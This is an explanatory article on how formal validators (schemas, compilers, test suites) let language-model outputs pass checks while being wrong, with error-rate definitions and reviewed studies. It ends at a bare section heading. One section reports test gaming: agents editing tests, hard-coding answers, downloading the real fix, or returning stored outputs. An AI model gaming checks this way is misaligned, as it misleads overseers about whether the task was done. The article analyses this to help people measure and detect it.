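# When formal validators help models pass checks without doing the task

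## What a validator checks and how to count the errors it misses

A formal validator is a program that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed mechanical rule. Schema checkers, compilers, type checkers, proof checkers and test suites are all validators. Developers run them on the output of language models because they take little compute and return the same result every time. In many systems, other software executes, merges or releases an output once the validator accepts it. But the rule usually covers only part of what the task requires.

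Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had a small language model turn meeting requests into JSON, a text format for structured data. When one request asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced an entry with the correct date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The entry was valid because the schema, a formal description of the fields an object must have and the values they may hold, required only that the duration be a whole number of at least 1. A calendar program would have accepted the entry and booked three hours.

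The validator tested whether the entry had the right form, but the task required the entry to match the request, and an entry can have the right form without matching. An output like this one, which passes the validator without doing the task, is an undetected error. Someone could tighten the schema until only the number 30 passed, but they would first have to read the request and work out the duration, which was the model's job.

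### What acceptance establishes

| Validator | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema checker | The data have the required fields, types and value ranges | Whether the values are right for this request |
| Compiler | The source text obeys the language's rules and translates into a program | Whether the program does what its user wants |
| Type checker | Operations receive and return values of the declared kinds | Which value of the right kind comes out |
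| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite | All other inputs, and whether the expected results were correct |

Schema checkers are limited by design. JSON Schema (2022), the published specification, defines validation as a set of constraints on the structure of data. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a working draft for its successor, add that a validation rule must not accept or reject on anything besides the schema and the input itself, so it can't take the user's request into account. A schema can also be too loose to catch errors in form. Ray's calendar schema required a start time to be two digits, a colon and two more digits, so 99:99 would pass.

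Compilers and type checkers examine a program without running it. *Writing Automated Tests*, a chapter of the manual for the Rust programming language, uses a function called `add_two` as its example. The compiler confirms that the function takes and returns an integer, but a version that adds 10 instead of 2 also compiles. Programmers write tests to catch such errors.

Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The tester can try only a tiny fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

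A proof checker avoids the sampling problem, since a single proof can cover infinitely many cases, but the statement being proved can still be wrong. The reference manual of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The strictest procedure it describes replays the proof where malicious code cannot interfere and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. This procedure would not catch a human error in the trusted copy.

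### Four outcomes and four rates

An output is right or wrong, and the validator accepts it or rejects it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, who studied programs that models had repaired after software updates, call the four combinations correct completion, false acceptance, false rejection and safe non-release. Write RA for the number of right outputs that the validator accepts, WA for wrong and accepted, RR for right and rejected, and WR for wrong and rejected. Four rates follow:

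- Undetected error rate: U = WA / (RA + WA + RR + WR)
- False acceptance rate: F = WA / (WA + WR)
- Wrong share of accepted: W = WA / (RA + WA)
- False rejection rate = RR / (RA + RR)

U, F and W have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. F is the share of wrong outputs that the validator accepts. People who use accepted outputs care about W, which depends on the model as well as the validator. W can be high even with a decent validator if the model is poor. U measures accepted wrong outputs as a share of all outputs. It equals F times the share of all outputs that are wrong, and also W times the share of all outputs that the validator accepts.

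Validators with almost the same W can differ in F and U. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited six validators for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. On the two main collections of model-written kernels, the audit reached a verdict on 364 and failed 268 of them. The validator from KernelBench, a kernel benchmark, had accepted 203 of the 268 failures and 88 good kernels. The validator from a rival system, KernelGYM, had accepted 233 of the failures and all 96 good kernels. W is therefore 69.8% for KernelBench and 70.8% for KernelGYM, but F is 75.7% against 86.9%, and U is 56% against 64%. Someone who compared only W would wrongly conclude that the two validators were about equally good at catching bad kernels.

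These figures also depend on what counts as wrong. Most of the failures were kernels that used an existing library for the core computation, although the auditors read the task as requiring the model to write it. These kernels could still produce perfect numerical output. Human reviewers, who allowed library use if the kernel declared it, found a W of 44% to 52% for the six validators on the same collections, compared with 56% to 71% in the audit.

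The literature has no agreed names for these rates, so two papers that both report "40% false acceptance" may be reporting different quantities. Li and colleagues call W the "false-accept rate" and F the "miss rate". Chen and colleagues use "false acceptance" for F, which they compute as a share of wrong repairs. *The Constraint Tax* calls U the "wrong-valid-schema rate". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), which tests validators on deliberately awkward outputs, calls F the "false-positive rate" and something very close to U the "exploit rate".

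False rejection matters because a validator can reach a low F by rejecting nearly everything. Model-written validators tend to do this. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates validators for agent tasks. On 33 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, its validators rejected 89% of the solutions that the researchers had cut or corrupted, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports false rejection rates of 58% to 92% for model-written test suites that nobody had checked against known correct solutions. In one batch of 164 suites, 115 ran properly but failed correct code because the model had miscalculated the expected outputs.

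F can be zero because the validator never checked the content. In one trial, Ray passed 80 wrong tool calls to jsonschema, an open-source schema checker. It accepted none of them, but they had all failed to parse as JSON, so the trial doesn't show how the checker handles a well-formed call with the wrong contents. The false rejection rate was also undefined because the set contained no correct calls.

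### Four uses of a validator

Validator access means any arrangement in which the validator's rule or verdict shapes the model's output. The four common arrangements differ in what the model receives.

A validator used as a filter gives the model no feedback. The model writes an output, the validator accepts or rejects it, and the system discards rejected outputs or picks among several candidates. For example, in CodeT, a method that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model writes both programs and tests, and the system ranks the programs by their agreement with the tests.

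With feedback, the model receives the validator's verdict, usually with some details, and tries again. A compiler's message gives a line number and the rule that the code broke, and a failing test often prints the input and the expected output. This is enough information for the model to find a bug, but also to write a special case that returns the expected output for that one input.

A constraint acts while the model is still writing. In constrained decoding, software blocks every next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the formal rule. A completed output therefore always conforms, and the model never receives an error message. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that responses will follow the supplied schema but "can still contain mistakes". It also says that if a user's input has nothing to do with the schema, the model will still try to fill in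 the fields and may invent values for them. If the model had replied to such an input in free form, a schema checker used afterwards as a filter might have rejected the reply, and somebody would have noticed the problem.

In training, the validator's verdict is used as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The model gets only a score for each output, but it gets many thousands of scores, and their effects last after the validator is gone. Ray points out that training can go wrong even if the model never sees the validator's code, because repeated reward is enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. The model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and join the codes into a twelve-digit answer, but the validator checks only the last two digits. An answer with a correct ending and a garbled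 beginning earns the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward doesn't favour doing the whole task.

One validator often has several of these uses at once. Li and colleagues audited kernel validators from systems that use the verdicts to set rewards, select candidates and support published claims about speed.

### An invented example

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 40 right and 60 wrong. The validator accepts all 40 right outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. Used as a filter, it passes 70 outputs and holds back 30. U is 30% (30 of 100), F is 50% (30 of 60), W is 43% (30 of 70), and the false rejection rate is zero.

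If the model then uses the validator's messages to revise the 30 rejected outputs until they all pass, 10 might become right and 20 stay wrong in some way the validator cannot detect.

| Arrangement | Right outputs in use | Wrong outputs in use | Held back | Wrong share of outputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Filter | 40 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Revision until acceptance | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

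Access to a validator can raise both useful output and undetected errors. Compared with the filter, feedback raised correct accepted work from 40 to 50 and undetected errors from 30 to 50. A team that tracked only completed tasks would see a clear improvement.

Here the team gains 10 correct outputs but takes on 20 undetected errors, so feedback helps only if an undetected error does less than half as much harm as a correct output does good. The harm would have to be even smaller than that, because the filter's 30 rejects had some value. The team knew those tasks were unfinished and could have done them by hand. After revision, 20 of them are still unfinished, but the team no longer knows which ones.

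Whether revision helps also depends on the baseline. Compared with a system with no validator, revision puts more right outputs and fewer wrong ones into use. Compared with the filter, it cannot reduce the number of undetected errors, because everything the filter accepted stays in use and revision can only add to it. W rises if more than 43% of the newly accepted outputs are wrong and falls if fewer are. In the example, 67% are wrong, so W rises. If the model had fixed 25 of the 30 properly, W would have dropped to 35%, although undetected errors would still have risen from 30 to 35.

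Drawing new outputs without feedback would give a result in between. If all the tasks were equally hard, the 30 rejects would split in the same proportion as the outputs accepted the first time, about 17 right and 13 wrong, and W would stay at 43%. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and the tasks the model fails on the first try are more often ones it cannot do, so fewer than 17 would be right.

After revision, F measured on the final set of outputs is 100%, because the validator accepted every wrong output in that set, even though its rule never changed. F measured on a fixed collection of outputs describes how the validator treats that collection, but it does not predict U once a model has started revising its work against the same validator.

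### Evidence about cause

The example assumes how the revisions turn out. To learn what happens in practice, a study has to run the same tasks with and without access to the validator, then judge both sets of outputs by another method, such as human review or tests the model never sees. *The Constraint Tax* uses this design. Ray gave the same problems to the same models under two conditions, one that asked for JSON in the prompt and one that enforced the schema token by token, and then checked the answers separately. A difference in wrong answers between the two conditions is evidence about the effect of enforcement.

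Most of the published numbers come from counting how many of the outputs a validator accepted are wrong. The figures in *KernelAudit* are counts of this kind, since the kernels were fixed before the audit began. A W of 70% is alarming for anyone who relies on the validator, but it cannot show that the validator caused any of the errors. The same model might have written the same bad kernels without a validator. Chen and colleagues come closer to showing cause, because they vary the gate while holding the repairing model's information fixed. Their design isolates which gate releases fewer wrong repairs, but it doesn't test whether seeing a gate's verdicts changes the repairs a model writes.

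Comparisons between models with and without validator feedback can also mislead. If the model with feedback gets five attempts and the other gets one, some of the difference in results comes from the extra attempts. A fair control would also get five attempts, with either no verdict or an uninformative one.

### Honest failure and gaming

Undetected errors have very different causes. A model may misread the request, or write code that handles the common cases and breaks on a rare one. It may also pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by editing them or hard-coding their answers, which is called test gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on training coding agents, distinguishes passive gaps in the tests from cases where an agent actively exploits leaked information, such as the real fix, which it can sometimes download. The tests in such training usually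 examine only the final state of the code, so undetected mistakes and test gaming are both recorded as passes.

Even people often find it hard to infer a model's intent from its output. In one case from *KernelAudit*, the correct result was zero for every input, and the model's kernel returned a stored zero without doing any visible work on the graphics processor. Its initial outputs matched, which was equally consistent with a clever simplification and with avoiding the task. When reviewers ran a fresh copy of the kernel, it returned an empty value instead of zero.

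The Lean manual recommends light checks for honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, and heavier checks for malicious ones. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category regardless of intent. That seems sensible for a check that decides whether to accept a proof, since it can't detect intent.

How to reduce the errors depends on their cause. More tests will catch code that fails on rare inputs, but not an agent that downloaded the project's own fix, because that code is correct and will pass any fair test. Downloading the fix is an error only if the task was for the agent to work out the fix itself, rather than just to get the bug fixed. In that case, the evidence is in the record of the agent's commands and network requests, which a test suite does not examine.

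## Schema checkers and well-formed wrong answers

Each keyword in a JSON schema sets one condition. In Ray's calendar task, `required` lists the six arguments a booking must have (title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic), `type` requires the duration to be an integer, and `additionalProperties` forbids extra fields. Enforcing these conditions through constrained decoding prevents objects that don't parse, but it also leaves the schema checker with nothing to reject.

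### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. Constrained decoding adds a grammar engine, a program that translates the schema into a grammar and tracks how far through it the output has got. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop:

1. The engine reads the latest token and updates its position in the grammar.
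2. It works out which tokens could legally come next.
3. The model scores all tokens, as it would without a schema.
4. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
5. The sampler picks from what remains, and the loop repeats.

The engine permits the end-of-output token only when the object is complete, so a finished output always parses. (The same loop can enforce a programming language's type rules.) The guarantee fails if the output hits a length limit before the object is complete, or if the engine implements the schema language incompletely. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. One engine, XGrammar, let through at least one invalid object in each of 38 categories.

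Once the model has written the field name `duration_minutes`, the calendar schema blocks letters and quotation marks but allows both 30 and 180, so the model still has to choose the number.

Blocking tokens can also disturb that choice. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to answer 89,000, but the grammar doesn't allow a comma inside a number, so the model may add an extra zero and write 890000. Masking works one token at a time and doesn't account for how probable the resulting answer is as a whole under the model. A schema whose only field is the answer can also hurt, because it leaves the model nowhere to write intermediate steps.

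### The main experiment in *The Constraint Tax*

Ray measured how schema enforcement affects three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. A program generated 1,000 problems with known answers in five families: two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds a key, true-or-false logic, and choosing the arguments of a calendar call. Each model answered every problem in five modes, for a total of 15,000 outputs. In three modes, the model answered in free text, with varying room for reasoning. In the fourth, the prompt asked for JSON, and in the fifth, constrained decoding enforced a schema that held only the answer.

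| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong (U) | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Wrong share of valid outputs (W) | 80% | 89% |

Enforcement raised U by 39.4 points, and most of the rise came from answers that were wrong anyway. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 38.5% of outputs were malformed. Right answers made up 7.7 points of that and wrong answers 30.8. Enforcement made every output well-formed, but the share that was both valid and right didn't rise. In net terms, about 31 of the 39 points are wrong answers that a schema checker would previously have rejected. The other 9 or so come from a drop in answer accuracy caused by enforcement.

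In arithmetic, enforcement cut right answers from 32.2% to 5.3%. But only about a tenth of the right answers in the prompted mode came in a valid object, so a program that accepted only valid objects would have received slightly more right answers with enforcement (5.3% against 3.3%), along with far more wrong ones. The harm is clearer in the key-tracking problems, where the models already produced valid JSON 98.7% of the time when asked, and enforcement still cut right answers from 29.0% to 16.5%.

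SmolLM2 gained from enforcement because its JSON had been so poor. Enforcement made another 53 of every 100 outputs valid. By subtraction, about 16 of those were right and 37 wrong, so undetected errors still rose more than twice as much as usable answers. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray switched to a different serving engine, while the Qwen results held.

Accuracy also fell in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, from 39.0% to 23.7%, and W rose from 53% to 76%.

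### The calendar task

The calendar task is the clearer test because malformed output doesn't affect its results. Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests that stated every detail of a meeting. A program then compared the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic in the model's object with the request. Every object was valid, whether the prompt asked for JSON or constrained decoding enforced the schema. Accuracy was 91.5% with the prompt and 48.0% with constrained decoding. Because the checker accepted every object, U and W are equal, and both rose from 8.5% to 52.0% under constrained decoding.

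The booking for Leo that came out at 180 minutes was typical. All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. The prompted mode produced 17 failures: 8 with only a wrong duration, 7 with only a wrong topic, and 2 with several errors. Enforcement therefore eliminated topic-only errors but produced many more wrong durations.

Ray doesn't explain why the duration went wrong. The test used one model and one schema, and nearly all the loss was in one field, so the cause could be a quirk in how this model writes numbers in that field under this engine. Ray repeated the answer-only test on a second engine, but not the calendar task. The 43.5-point drop shows that enforcement can do serious harm without changing validity, but it is poor evidence of how much harm to expect elsewhere.

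### Solving first and packaging afterwards

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem in free text and applying the schema only when the model formats its answer. A smaller study compared this with other approaches on four small models, using 20 problems per task family. U and W in the table are calculated from the published validity and accuracy.

| Arrangement | Valid | Valid and right | U | W |
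|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 70.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 65% |
| Schema with answer only, enforced | 99.0% | 26.8% | 72.2% | 73% |
| Schema with rationale and answer, enforced | 97.8% | 36.5% | 61.3% | 63% |
| Free solution first, enforced packaging second | 100.0% | 40.7% | 59.3% | 59% |

Late packaging gave the most right answers and the lowest W, and it doesn't interfere with the model's reasoning. But U was still 14 points higher than with a plain request for JSON, because wrong answers no longer came out malformed, which removed an accidental warning.

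*The Constraint Tax* also lists a late-packaging result of 91.5% for the calendar task. That figure comes from reformatting the prompted outputs, which were already valid, so it isn't a separate test of the remedy.

Better evidence comes from *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered freely in one call and reformatted its answer in a second. Compared with answering and formatting at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2.

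### Whether the request or the enforcement does the harm

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the request for a format. Their open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it would still have released many more wrong answers. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be malformed, U would have risen from about 24% to 41%.

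Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the reverse on 200 grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Asking for JSON slightly raised the scores of two of three models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing a JSON grammar then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The first two drops are not far from the average that Lee and colleagues report, so the disagreement comes largely from Llama, which they didn't test.

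Geng and colleagues tested that Llama model, also on GSM8K, and found that enforcement raised accuracy from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Verma's figures for the same model were 80.5% without enforcement and 55.2% with it. The accuracies without enforcement are almost identical, so the difference probably comes from the schema or the serving software. Geng and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field before the answer, which fits Ray's finding that a rationale field helps, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly. A developer can't predict how enforcement will affect accuracy from a published average for "small models", or even from a result for the same model under another schema.

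### When the format was the only mistake

Schema enforcement works best when the model has the right value but writes it in the wrong form. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave 14 tasks to five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with and without enforcement. On a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98", where the schema required a number. When enforcement blocked the quotation mark, the models wrote the correct number, and their score rose from 0 to 1. Across all tasks, validity ranged from 79% to 100% by model without enforcement and was 100% for every model with it. The content score of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with the better of two enforcement engines.

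Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without enforcement, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls under enforcement and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring program checked only that the required parameters were present, not what they contained. Chavan calls this a hollow rescue. Neither the schema check nor the study's own scoring detected the error.

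Chavan concludes that the remaining errors depend on model size, because the smallest model still had the largest gap. The evidence for this is weak, because one task in 14 is worth 7 points, more than the 5.7-point gap, and only the six extraction and function-calling tasks had expected answers to compare with. The type of task also can't explain why Chavan's models gained and Ray's calendar model lost, since both had to copy details from a request into fields.

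Verma's function-calling tests used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose checker compares each call's function and arguments with the expected ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, so enforcement changed nothing for them, and about 45% of their calls remained wrong. Enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's validity from 84.5% to 100% but its accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%, adding nearly two valid but wrong calls for each correct one.

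Some requests in the benchmark suited none of the available functions, so the right response was to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call for 91.5% of these requests, and Mistral-7B for only 46.0%. A schema describes what a call must look like, so checking against it can't detect a well-formed call that the model shouldn't have made.

### Larger models

Newer commercial models mostly cope with JSON. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with an enforced JSON schema than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also coped with JSON, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% with an enforced XML grammar. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating, and any format checker would accept these as answers. The same model lost less than 3 points when the prompt asked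 for XML but nothing enforced it, so enforcement caused the errors here.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that asking for structured output lowers a model's accuracy only when the task is near the limit of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on hard mathematics problems with or without a request for JSON. On harder problems from the AIME competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when asked for JSON, though the difference is only 7 problems out of 133. Fan requested JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce it.

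Fan also reports that Haiku 4.5, which Lee and colleagues found unaffected, fell by 36 points. Fan's prompt called for a long object with the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, while Lee and colleagues' prompt called for only a reasoning field and an answer. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to outputs that hit the token limit. A truncated object doesn't parse, so a schema checker in a working system would catch those failures.

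The interface can matter more than the format. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote the arguments without reasoning first, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text. None of these studies covers the newest models, so it is unclear how far the problem persists in them.

### Documents and database queries

Well-formed errors are also common in extracting data from documents, which involves less reasoning than competition mathematics. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 scanned pages and 115 meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. On the passages, GPT-5.4 returned valid objects 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its objects were right in every field. In one transcript, meeting participants set a product's target age at 15 to 35 years, but a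 model recorded 25 to 35, an error that can only be found by checking the transcript.

The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the errors. "United States" counts as wrong where the expected value is "American", and a list in a different order loses marks. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model appears in the ranking. *SO-Bench* (2025) found the same pattern in extraction from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the schema nearly 98% of the time, and every model did worse on the contents of the fields.

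Most of these figures are counts that don't compare enforced with unenforced output. Singh and colleagues made that comparison for three models on the meeting transcripts. Enforcement raised the validity of Gemini 2.5 Flash's output from 86.0% to 95.6% and the share of correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. Invalid objects scored zero, so having fewer of them raises the share of correct values even if the valid objects are no more accurate. Dividing that share by the validity rate gives the share of correct values within valid objects, which changed by less than one percentage point for all three models, so Gemini's gain came mostly from producing more valid objects. GPT-5.4's validity fell from 86.9% to 80.8% under enforcement, possibly because of the benchmark's 2,048-token limit.

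Forcing a model to write valid database queries can turn visible failures into invisible ones. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) made diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, follow SQL grammar and use the database's table and column names. With the model Dream-7B, the share of queries that met these rules rose from 72.2% to 100%, but the share that returned the right results rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%. Almost all the queries that had broken the rules now followed them but returned the wrong data.

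For configuration files, Geng and colleagues measured only validity, using schemas from Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced valid output for 56% of these schemas unaided and 91% with the best engine.

### The case for schemas

Malformed output can crash the program that receives it, and each rejection means another attempt or a person's time. In Ray's main experiment, 39% of the right answers in the prompted mode came in objects that a schema checker would have rejected. If the right answer is usually there and only the format is wrong, enforcing the schema saves answers that the system would otherwise discard.

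Dang and Ermon give the best example. Only 36.0% of Dream-7B's function calls in Python syntax followed the rules. Enforcing the rules raised the share of correct calls from 22.4% to 69.7%. The table includes this result and the other tests for which U and W can be calculated, assuming every correct output was also valid. Each cell gives the figure without enforcement, then with it.

| Test | Valid (%) | Valid and right (%) | U (%) | W (%) |
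|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray: three small models, five task families | 61.5 → 100 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 49.5 → 88.9 | 80.5 → 88.9 |
| Ray: Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 48.0 | 8.5 → 52.0 | 8.5 → 52.0 |
| Verma: Qwen3-8B, function calls | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 | 32.5 → 42.5 | 38.5 → 42.5 |
| Dang and Ermon: Dream-7B, database queries | 72.2 → 100 | 52.7 → 53.0 | 19.5 → 47.0 | 27.0 → 47.0 |
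| Dang and Ermon: Dream-7B, Python function calls | 36.0 → 100 | 22.4 → 69.7 | 13.6 → 30.3 | 37.8 → 30.3 |

U rose in every row, even where enforcement worked well. W fell only for the Python function calls, where most of the newly valid outputs were right. Enforcement there added 47 right calls and 17 wrong ones per 100 requests, which many developers would accept. For the database queries, it added 27 wrong answers and almost no right ones.

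Undetected errors needn't increase if the formal rule covers the whole task. Dang and Ermon also tested Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their constraint required every step to be correct arithmetic and the final result to equal the target, so any output that satisfied it was a solution. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. Few real tasks allow this, because somebody would have to work out the answer before writing it into the rule, as with the 30 minutes in Leo's booking.

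Whether enforcement helps therefore depends largely on what the malformed outputs contain, which a team can check before switching it on. Ray advises measuring the prompt-only version first and tracking the rate of valid but wrong outputs alongside validity. If the rejected outputs mostly contain right answers, enforcement will make those answers usable. If they are mostly wrong, the checker is already catching those errors, and enforcement will let them pass.

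## Compilers, type checkers and linters

A compiler gives the model error messages to work from, whereas schema enforcement blocks tokens without feedback. But the model can clear an error without making the program do what the task requires.

### The feedback loop

In a compiler feedback loop, the model writes a program and the compiler checks it. If the program doesn't compile, a script adds it and the error messages to the prompt, and the model tries again until a program compiles or the attempts run out.

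*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in Rust. A function has to read the priority from a message's fixed-size header, remove the header and format the rest of the message for a log. In the model's first version, a variable called `tag` points to the header inside the message. The next line removes the header, and the line after that reads `tag` to find the priority. Rust doesn't let a program change text while a variable it will read later still points into that text, so the compiler rejects the function and identifies the conflicting lines. The model then fixes the problem by making `tag` a separate copy of the header.

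Two other edits, both about as short as the correct one, would also have removed the error. The model could have deleted the line that removes the header, but every log entry would then have contained the header as well as the message. Or it could have swapped the first two lines, so that the function removed the header first and then read the priority from the opening characters of the message body. The compiler checks only that the lines no longer conflict, not which edit the task needs.

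### Turning machine code back into source

Decompilation turns a program's machine code back into source code. *HELIOS* (Achamyeleh, Thomare and Al Faruque, 2026) gives a general-purpose model the rough C code produced by Ghidra, a standard decompiler, along with a text description of the program's branches and loops, and prompts it to write a clean version. If the result doesn't compile, the model receives the error messages and gets one more attempt. The original program's tests, which the model doesn't see, then show whether the new source does the same job.

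On MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, feedback raised the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs that compiled from 64.9% to 96.0%, and the share that passed the tests from 46.4% to 58.4%. If compiling is the only gate, U is the share of programs that compiled but failed the tests, and it rose from 18.6% to 37.5%. For every 31 additional programs that compiled, 12 passed the tests and 19 failed. The table repeats the calculation for HumanEval, a similar collection. Each cell gives the figure without feedback, then with it.

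| Test | Compiles (%) | Right (%) | U (%) | W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 64.9 → 96.0 | 46.4 → 58.4 | 18.6 → 37.5 | 28.6 → 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 85.2 → 94.9 | 49.2 → 53.2 | 36.0 → 41.7 | 42.3 → 43.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HumanEval | 89.6 → 96.5 | 50.3 → 55.9 | 39.3 → 40.6 | 43.9 → 42.1 |

The large rise on MBPP may not be real, because the published tables disagree about how many programs compiled before feedback. For programs built without compiler optimisation, one table gives 81.3% and two others give about 95%. If the higher figure is right, feedback lowered U on those programs from 35.2% to 26.6%, and also lowered it on the five other processor types in the study.

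Most of the wrong programs in the 37.5% would have failed at the next build step, linking, which joins a compiled function to the rest of the program. Programs that failed to link made up about 25 percentage points, and those that linked but failed the tests made up only 13. When programs had to link as well as compile to pass the check, U on MBPP fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. This drop is odd because the loop stops revising a program once it compiles and links, so feedback can't have repaired any of the wrong programs that had already linked. Either the two conditions started from different first drafts or one of the figures is wrong.

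The HumanEval results are more consistent. U rose for both models when compiling was the gate, and it rose more when linking was the gate, from 10.3% to 18.5% for Gemini and from 17.0% to 26.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini. But the condition with feedback also allowed a second attempt, which the study did not control for.

Compile rates can also rise while correctness falls. When GPT-4.1 Mini was given only Ghidra's output on HumanEval, 71.4% of its programs compiled and 58.0% were correct. With the full system, 96.5% compiled but only 55.9% were correct, so U, the share that compiled but were wrong, rose from 13.4% to 40.6%. Achamyeleh and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the HumanEval problems, which would have inflated its score with the plain prompt.

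### Feedback while the model is still writing

In an ordinary loop, the model finishes the file before the compiler runs, and an early mistake can cause many later ones. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues run the compiler on unfinished Rust code instead. Their software closes open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to the ordinary compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, generation stops and the model starts again with the error message. In the median case, this catches an error 3 lines after the line the compiler would eventually report, compared with 89 lines when the compiler runs only on the finished file.

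The study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small command-line tools with library functions that had recently changed. The table averages the results over all models and both tasks.

| Share of outputs | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during and after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 34.1% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
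| Right | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Compiles and is wrong (U) | 7.7% | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Wrong share of those that compile (W) | 22.5% | 24.9% | 27.5% |

Feedback on finished programs more than doubled the number of correct ones. It made another 45 of every 100 outputs compile, of which 33 were right and 12 wrong. That is worthwhile for a team that tests its code before using it. The extra feedback during writing added 7.6 compiling programs per 100, but slightly more than half of them were wrong.

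U was much higher in the translation task, where it rose from 13.2% without feedback to 34.8% with both kinds. For the tools that used changed library functions, it rose from 2.1% to 12.9%. This is probably because the library-change task was built around a mistake that the compiler can detect. If a function now takes different arguments, the error message identifies almost exactly what the model got wrong, whereas a translated library can compile and still differ from the original in many ways. Claude Opus 4.8's compile errors in translation fell from 51.8% to 2.6%, while the share of its outputs that compiled but were wrong rose from 16.2% to 35.1%.

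The models had one attempt without feedback and up to 15 or 20 rounds with it, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain. The two feedback arrangements had the same overall limit, so comparing them is fairer.

### Type rules enforced during generation

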